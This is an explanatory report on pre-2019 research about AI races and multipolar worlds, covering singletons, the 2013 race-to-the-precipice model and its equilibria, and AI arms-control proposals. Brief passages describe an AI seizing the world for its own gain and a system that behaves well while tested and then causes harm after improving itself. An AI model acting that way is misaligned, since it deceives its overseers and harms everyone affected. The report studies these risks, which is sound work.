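# Research before 2019 on making a world of many powerful AI systems safe

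## One dominant AI or many: the two responses and the terms needed

Several AI systems, each more capable than any human organisation, might one day exist under different owners. Competition among them, or among the companies and states that build them, could be dangerous even if every system did what its owner wanted. A developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to skip safety tests. Two finished systems might fight over resources even though a bargain would leave both better off. Researchers who worried about this before 2019 responded in two ways. Some wanted to prevent the competition by having a single AI, state or global authority become strong enough to settle every dispute. Others accepted that there would be many systems and developers, and looked for treaties, institutions and software designs that would make their dealings safe.

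A later criticism, the neglect charge, is that early AI safety researchers pictured one superintelligent agent (an AI far beyond human ability) and paid too little attention to dangers arising among many. How much work of the second kind existed bears on whether this criticism is fair. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* extends the criticism to recent forecasts, most of which end with one government-backed project or one escaped AI.

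### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the first response its main term. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom treats two of the agency's powers as essential: preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom wrote the paper up from remarks he first made in 2002, and a journal published it in 2006.

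The definition does not specify who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Two of Bostrom's other examples have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their shared values would together form an agency in his broad sense. A moral code could also become a singleton if it required followers to favour other followers and prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. Once enough agents had adopted it and could detect and punish breaches, even those who cared nothing for the code would benefit from joining, and it would spread to everyone. A singleton's inhabitants could still pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a superintelligent singleton might enforce a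 few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

What these arrangements share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's case for a good singleton rests on four of them:

- Arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.
- A race to colonise space, in which competing settlers burn through resources that all could have shared. Bostrom relies here on a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson.
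- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. The winner might then form a singleton of its own, so the argument is for creating a fairer one beforehand.
- Harmful evolution. Competition rewards whatever reproduces best, which need not be anything worth having, and a singleton could change what it rewards.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom later added the possibility that attack becomes easier than defence at some level of technology, so that a world of many independent powers is never secure.

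The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today, a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, face invasion, or reform after seeing its neighbours flourish. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance its rule might never end. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself as a partial safeguard. Creating a singleton by force while others still hold significant power carries its own risks. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

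The definition is broad enough to cause problems. In a 2008 blog discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a widely shared moral code with provisions for its own defence counts as a singleton, and another reader answered that by this standard the world already had one. A strong enough treaty body would also count, which makes it harder to distinguish preventing competition from regulating it. Some recent writers use a narrower term. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* reserves "AI singleton" for one AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. "Singleton" alone keeps Bostrom's wider meaning.

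### How one system could come to dominate

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none can dominate the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines the idea more loosely as any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world, a definition that would include a world without powerful AI.

Whether the world ends up with one dominant AI or many depends largely on whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced this phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the era, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating rivals can also be harder than destroying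 them, because a party able to destroy its rivals may still be unable to protect itself from them. A party that has the advantage could also choose not to use it to become a singleton.

There are few clear historical examples of the concept. In an online discussion that Grace (2014) hosted, *Superintelligence 7*, one participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and might have survived the loss of a few cities too. Grace added that the United States was itself a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found domination much harder.

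An AI project would be a small group, and in the same discussion the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated the gap. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would command a modest fraction of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. Christiano concluded that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but that without one there was little reason to think AI exceptional.

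The usual reason for expecting a jump of that size is the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow once AI systems design their own successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine. This argument leaves open whether the gains would stay within one project or spread across many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of one of the first AI safety organisations, later devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to that question, using the terms "local" and "distributed" for the two kinds of explosion.

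### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over the two responses on a shared blog in November 2008. Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* warned that expecting a contest for total victory can cause one. If a substantial group believes that everything depends on getting a technology first, it will share nothing and tolerate little dissent, and others may then have to behave the same way. Hanson's example was brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which could make one company enormously rich. He argued that most conflicts take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He thought it would be far better for the new firms to seek profits and let themselves become dependent on one another, each expecting the rest to do the same.

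Yudkowsky replied that the danger lay in the technology, not in people's attitudes to it. If progress is smooth, nobody can take everything, even when participants keep their discoveries to themselves. If progress is steeper, a participant who hoards discoveries will pull ahead as the gains compound, but sharing prevents this. Progress may also contain cliffs, where one more discovery lets somebody take over the world, however freely everyone had shared before. Yudkowsky thought that AI had cliffs. He put little trust in trade as a restraint, because an AI that could take over and had no concern for people might gain, to use illustrative figures, 10 units of value from trade and 1,000 from seizing everything.

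*Singletons Rule OK* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues firmly for a singleton and calls a future without one "obviously abhorrent". In his view, many entities, each able to attack any other, would spend vast resources on defence and race to consume the rest, and nobody could stop the owner of a distant computer from torturing the minds inside it. If no AI could improve quickly enough to take over, his fallback was a constitutional system that uploaded human minds would set up and control by majority vote. The post also mentions binding agreements that parties enforce by inspecting source code or by continuous monitoring. It does not develop these ideas, though they include two of the central tools of the other approach.

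One reader objected that a tyrant would eventually seize control of a singleton, whoever set it up, with no prospect of freedom returning. This reader preferred contending powers, even if they caused many casualties. Another answered that being corrupted by power is a human tendency that an AI need not have, but partly conceded that this doesn't address the people who build the AI. Shulman argued in favor of a singleton that it can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back a wave of self-replicating colonists.

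Hanson's and Yudkowsky's values were closer than their language suggested. Hanson agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose its kind, and said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if its premises were true. But he did not accept the forecast that an AI would go from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week, faster than any competing team could react. If that forecast was wrong, a project that announced a plan for its AI to take over the world could provoke serious conflict for no gain. The economist James Miller suggested that both men could be right about different periods, if many emulations competed for a long time before an intelligence explosion. In that case, keeping a world of many powerful systems safe would matter even to someone who expected a single winner in the end.

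### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Both sides made assumptions about how rational competitors behave. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example of competition going wrong, called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with an interest in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, which is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, each receives a token sentence. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, yet both would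 be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Player 1 defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Either way, player 1 gains one point by defecting, and player 2 loses two.

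A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. The result is the same for any payoffs that rank defecting alone highest, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone.

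Two AI developers deciding whether to finish their safety tests may be in this position, but only if their payoffs follow this order. If skipping the tests is likely enough to destroy the developer who skips them, defecting alone may be worth less than mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium too, but each developer needs assurance that the other will cooperate. The standard argument also assumes a single round in which neither player can see how the other will decide. Repeated play, penalties under a treaty, access to the other side's code, or a singleton that orders both to cooperate can each change the result.

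The same structure can arise in larger groups, where researchers call it a social dilemma. Each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect. The usual example is a common pasture where every farmer prefers to graze a cow, but if too many do, the pasture is ruined for everyone.

### What counts as mitigation work

Research counts as mitigation work if it accepts that several powerful AI systems or developers will exist and tries to make their interaction safe. A clear early example is a talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in October 2007. A participant in Grace's discussion transcribed part of it. Omohundro proposed a large population of AIs and humans under a common constitution, with AIs watching other AIs because humans would be too slow. A forecast of a multipolar world does not count unless it offers a way to make that world safer. An argument for one benevolent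 AI counts as singleton-seeking instead, even when fear of competition motivates it. This report covers research through the end of 2018, because later work is not evidence of what early researchers paid attention to.

Some research is hard to classify as work on multi-agent safety. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single round. The result is plainly useful for a world of many AI systems, but the paper cites philosophical decision theory as its inspiration and does not state safety as its purpose. Critch's work is a clearer case, because he extended the result to programs with limited computing power and named the design of cooperative real-world agents as an eventual aim. Experiments on how learning programs behave in social dilemmas are also hard to classify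 when their designers had no catastrophe in mind. Such work belongs in the record as research that could help, but it is weaker evidence of concern about multi-agent dangers than research done to address them.

Models of a race to build AI are a doubtful case for another reason. Many of the choices developers make in these models are about safety, but if the first team to finish takes control of everything, the model includes competition only until that team finishes. Such a model can count as mitigation work on the danger from competition among developers, but it doesn't address the danger from competition among finished systems.

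## Models of a race between AI developers

The best-known early model of such a race came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. It assumes that the first AI would be so powerful that only the first team to finish matters. *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016.

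### The 2013 model

There are n teams, each with a random capability c, where every value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A careful team can therefore lose to a less capable one. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.6 scores 0.8 and loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.9 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

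Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that seldom changes the winner. If μ is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions nearly always wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take none.

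Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

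With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. Suppose every team sets its safety level at s = ax, for some fraction a, so that the most capable team wins. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself, which raises its chance of winning by ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − a)μⁿ⁻¹). Each such win raises its payoff by aex. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε times the chance that it was already the most capable, (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a = 1/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. A team therefore chooses safety x/k, or 1 if its capability is k or more.

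With public information, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two strongest teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If Δ is at least e, the leader can take full precautions.

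Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign gives the probability of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en), at most 1 | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | x/k, at most 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e, at most 1 | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

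The original report prints the numerator in the first private-information formula as "µn", which is easy to misread as a power. It is the product of μ and n, which follows from the integral. The strongest of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1), and dividing that by k gives the winner's average safety. Reading the term as a power would give five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 a disaster probability of 1 − 32/30, which is below zero.

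### A worked example

In an example with two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, skill matters somewhat more than risk-taking and the teams are bitter rivals. With no information, both teams take full precautions because μ equals en, and the risk is zero. With private information, each team sets its safety level at x/2, half its capability. The stronger team's capability averages 4/3 and its safety averages 2/3, so the risk is 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. The lead also averages 2/3, but the cap reduces the winner's average safety to 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

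The table adds the results for five teams and for half as much enmity, all with μ = 2:

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

Risk rises with information in every row, which the paper calls surprising. A team that does not know its strength has an average chance of winning, so it has an average amount to lose by being reckless. A team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful, so it loses little by skimping on safety. Stronger teams then have to skimp too, or weaker ones will overtake them. When every team's strength is public, close contests add to the danger, because a leader with a rival just behind must give up almost all safety to stay ahead, however capable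 both teams are.

This also explains why private information becomes much safer than public information as skill matters more. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, the winner is reckless if the second team is close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 0.33 to 0.08 under private information, but only from 0.42 to 0.23 under public information.

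Private information becomes riskier than public information when enmity is below 1 and skill matters little. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 0.78 with private information and 0.67 with public information. The two risks are equal when μ is just under 1.7. Low enmity lets a leader whose lead is public choose more safety, because Δ/e grows quickly as e falls. It has much less effect when capabilities are private, because k never falls below 1, so a team with capability 0.3 never chooses safety above 0.3. The no-information case remains the safest throughout.

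Adding teams raises the risk in the public-information case, and also in the no-information case whenever there is any risk. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk if μ is high, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But adding teams starts to lower the risk only when μ reaches about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%, so this is a poor argument for encouraging more competitors.

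### Remedies

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that funders could favour technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage, which amounts to raising μ. They also suggested that groups and nations could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Teams that trusted one another could also agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium allows, which is the aim of arms control. Armstrong and colleagues thought merging was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, though it also concentrates control of AI in fewer hands, a drawback the model does not include.

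Their advice on information is more tentative. They would encourage openness where skill and enmity both matter little, and secrecy where either matters more, but note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Changing how much the teams know also reduces risk the least in the worked example. Among five bitter rivals, hiding capabilities that had been public lowers the risk from 0.672 to 0.667. Halving enmity lowers it to 0.452, and merging the five teams into two lowers it to 0.417.

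### Who enters the race

The 2013 model starts with a fixed number of teams. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economists Naudé and Dimitri asked which teams would enter at all. They used an all-pay contest, in which losers don't get their spending back. If two teams spend x₁ and x₂ on research, the first succeeds with probability a₁x₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂), where a₁ is the highest chance of success the first team's technology allows and b₁ reflects how hard the research is.

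Naudé and Dimitri assumed that each team maximises its chance of winning and will spend until its expected profit is zero. Each team then has a "competition coefficient", which is a divided by the cost of a unit of research, minus b. Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, unless several tie. If the prize is worth 1, a unit of research costs 0.1, and b is 1 for both teams, a team with a = 0.8 has a coefficient of 7 and a team with a = 0.6 has a coefficient of 5. The stronger team spends 7 units, and the weaker one stays out because it could not break even. If the stronger team instead maximises profit, it spends less, and the weaker team enters. The weaker team then spends 3.5 units and the stronger team spends 1.5.

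Naudé and Dimitri concluded that few teams would ever compete seriously, perhaps half a dozen, and found this reassuring. The 2013 model is less reassuring, because five teams are enough to produce a 60% risk when μ = 2 and e = 1. Naudé and Dimitri's own model cannot show whether so few teams would be safe, since its teams choose how much to spend but not how careful to be.

They address safety through their policy proposals. A government would rate the winning AI's friendliness from 0 to 1 and set a higher tax for a lower rating, so that an AI rated 0.3 would face a 70% tax. A high enough rate would make the research unprofitable. The tax works only as a deterrent, because it cannot undo a disaster, and developers must believe that the rating will be accurate. They also proposed a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of dominance. They expected this to raise spending and improve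 the quality of research, but acknowledged that it would also make the dominant AI more likely to arrive. Their third main proposal was for a coalition of governments, such as the European Union, to commission the AI and specify its constraints, which they described as essentially nationalising it.

### When the best score does not always win

The 2013 model assumes that the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager called both assumptions extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They relaxed both for a race between two teams and published the results as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

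In the new model, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead in score, d, and on a number m, called decisiveness. The chance is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 73% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

As in the earlier model, teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as teams that know their own capability, but whether public information is more dangerous than private information now depends on m. In a simulated race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information was more dangerous when m was above about 6 and safer when it was below. When luck plays a larger part, at lower m, a leader with a close rival gains less by cutting corners, so both sides quickly become more careful. Teams that cannot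 see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly, because neither learns that it is too far behind to bother. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness about capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and can become dangerous near the end.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented some of that race. But information can also speed up a race, as when the launch of the first Soviet satellite revealed a close contest and made the United States hurry. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not independent tests of it.

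The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. In this version of the model, the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. With no information and maximum enmity, lowering γ from 1 to 1/2 halves the safety each team chooses, unless both would otherwise have taken full precautions. Each team now bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness, as with pollution. The loser also tends to be the weaker team, which has usually taken fewer precautions. This version is closer to a world with several powerful AI systems, though the systems still do not interact after the race.

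Other assumptions have received less attention. *To regulate or not (2019)* replaces the single contest with many rounds, in which the fastest participant earns a small prize each time and a much larger one at the end, so participants can benefit from cutting corners long before anyone finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the assumptions that safety slows a team by a known, fixed amount and that a team's level of precaution is its actual chance of avoiding disaster. Real developers don't know either number. A team that underestimates the danger will take too few precautions, which makes it more likely to win, so honest mistakes could make a race worse than these models imply.

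### Talking about a race

The 2013 model can represent both sides of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 dispute, since enmity depends on people's attitudes and μ depends mostly on the technology. If Hanson was right that expecting a race can cause one, then describing AI development as a race is dangerous.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners. They acknowledged that the race narrative reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of talented researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. The paper shared a best-paper award at a major conference on AI and ethics that year, a sign that concern about competition had spread beyond the small group of people who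 expected an intelligence explosion.

In these models, talk alone could do damage by changing what leaders believe. If leaders come to see a rival's success as a catastrophe, e rises. If they believe a tiny lead will decide the outcome, they behave as though m were high. Either belief, even if false, makes cutting corners on safety look worthwhile.

The idea of an AI race has since spread. Large technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. In June 2026 a group of British experts repeated the older warning in essays from Cambridge, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. They argued that the framing is powerful less because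 it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

### A training delay in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a decision of the kind these models describe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. In the key passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

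In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought the no-information case was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Amodei's estimates are closer to the case of public information and a narrow gap, where the model predicts the least safety. A developer in that position can accept a six-week delay for extra precautions if its lead is longer than six weeks, or if it doesn't think its rivals' success would be a disaster. Otherwise the delay makes a less careful rival more likely to finish first.

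Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

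Amodei argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland's group would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused and kept racing, the group would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback closely resembles the leader's strategy under public information in the 2013 model, which is to use its whole lead for safety and no more.

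## Arms control over an intelligence explosion

The obvious precedent for a treaty to slow AI is nuclear arms control, in which rivals with little trust in each other limited their weapons and let each other check compliance. In two early papers, one written with Armstrong, Shulman examined how far that precedent applies to AI.

### The nuclear comparison

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, took up a dispute about regulating AI to slow it down. Several authors had called for such regulation because an intelligence explosion might move too fast for people to deliberate about it or supervise it. Others replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to its abstract, the paper discusses how software with human abilities differs from nuclear weapons, but the abstract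 does not state which side the differences favour.

In their 2011 paper, an extended abstract posted on the blog of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that controlling AI would benefit states more than controlling nuclear weapons, but would also be harder.

Part of the gain from arms control comes from the size of the advantage an intelligence explosion could give a state. Better drones do little to upset the balance between great powers, because a state with slightly outdated drones can still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion could upset the balance by speeding up the development of all other technology. If a state's AI systems made its research a hundred times faster, for example, it would make the equivalent of fifty years of ordinary progress before a rival six months behind began its own explosion.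 Shulman and Armstrong thought a state was much more likely to be able to safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival if it led by many technological generations than if it led by one.

Leads of months or years are plausible, judging by the history of nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American bomb programme, took four years to catch up.

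AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how dangerous it is to develop, as opposed to use. Scientists in the American programme considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, but a formal analysis confirmed it only after the first tests. Because the estimated risk was so small, the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious chance of extinction.

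Shulman and Armstrong thought the risk of a serious accident with AI could be substantial. A system might behave well while it was weak and under test, then cause great harm after improving itself. They believed that patient, centralised work could very probably avoid such accidents, but that it might not be possible in a race. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner. The states that were most optimistic or careless about the risk would also tend to move ahead. The full paper was to include a mathematical model of this, with ingredients similar to those of the race model they published with Bostrom in 2013.

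These differences make a treaty more valuable than it is in the nuclear case. When a state acquires nuclear weapons, existing nuclear powers can deter it and protect their allies, so other states can tolerate the change. A state that starts an intelligence explosion endangers everyone at once, by causing an accident or by becoming dominant, even if it never meant to attack anybody.

### Why AI would be harder to control

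AI has both civilian and military uses. Each advance brings economic and humanitarian benefits, and in 2011 the danger seemed distant and hard to predict. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They had more hope for an agreement that allowed slower development, with stricter safety measures and benefits for all the powers.

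Such an agreement would depend on the parties being able to verify each other's compliance. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong described AI research as needing only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member's territory, which the two called "incredibly intrusive".

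An AI treaty would also be hard to enforce. If a state builds forbidden warheads, others can usually impose sanctions after they find out, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. The treaty's members would therefore need to detect cheating early enough to respond. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might eventually help enforce safety rules, which raises the question of who would control those systems.

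### Replies before 2019

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis had already dismissed the prospect of a treaty. He argued that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, since such weapons bring strength and prestige and international institutions could not verify a ban on making them (quoted in Tomasik, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, 2013). This objection is strong if states see AI only as a source of power, but weaker if they also fear that their own project could destroy them, because a state has little to gain from a weapon it expects to lose control of.

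Tomasik, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, thought that governments would probably end up controlling advanced AI, or at least working closely with the companies that built it. Hostility between governments would encourage them to take risks and make them more inclined to use AI as a weapon. His remedies included better verification, stronger international institutions, more trade, and less nationalism. He noted that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. Making them care less is the same remedy as reducing enmity in the 2013 race model.

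Tomasik also reported that in 1986 the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood had found no agreement that stopped a technological change the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. Greenwood later judged a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but even that treaty banned only one application of known technology. Tomasik could point to successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. This history is only partly encouraging for AI, because a treaty against an intelligence explosion would have to stop research from advancing, which is harder than limiting the number of weapons that states already know how to build.

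A friend of Tomasik's worried that discussing an AI arms race would cause governments to start one. Tomasik thought the risk was small, since the idea was already familiar from films. He also argued that governments could not develop verification without knowing what to verify, and that considering the matter decades in advance would give them time to negotiate before anyone fell far behind. Still, he suspected that direct technical research on AI safety was a better use of money than work on international cooperation.

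Restraint can also come from scientists. Grace's 2015 case study describes how the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s, urged colleagues to keep research on chain reactions secret from Germany. Some agreed, but a French team published its results in 1939. A single refusal can defeat voluntary secrecy, just as it can defeat an AI pause.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, considered a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. They doubted that such deterrence would keep the peace once states had AGI. A hostile government could use AGI to wreck a rival's economy or disable its power grid without firing a missile. Besides states and companies,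 small groups of hackers might build or release their own systems.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy first proposed putting a special United Nations agency in charge of building the world's first and only AGI. Countries would contribute resources equitably, as they had to the International Space Station, and safety requirements would apply at every stage. The countries that built the space station kept their national space programmes without harming the joint one. But a national AGI programme kept in reserve would defeat the purpose of a joint project, so members would still have to check that nobody was running one. The two researchers recommended several layers of policy, so that one could compensate if another failed.

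### Counting chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shulman had worked in 2011 under its earlier name, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The plan relies on a change that Shulman and Armstrong did not foresee. Training a leading AI model now takes thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers, so inspectors have something to look for. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

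The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

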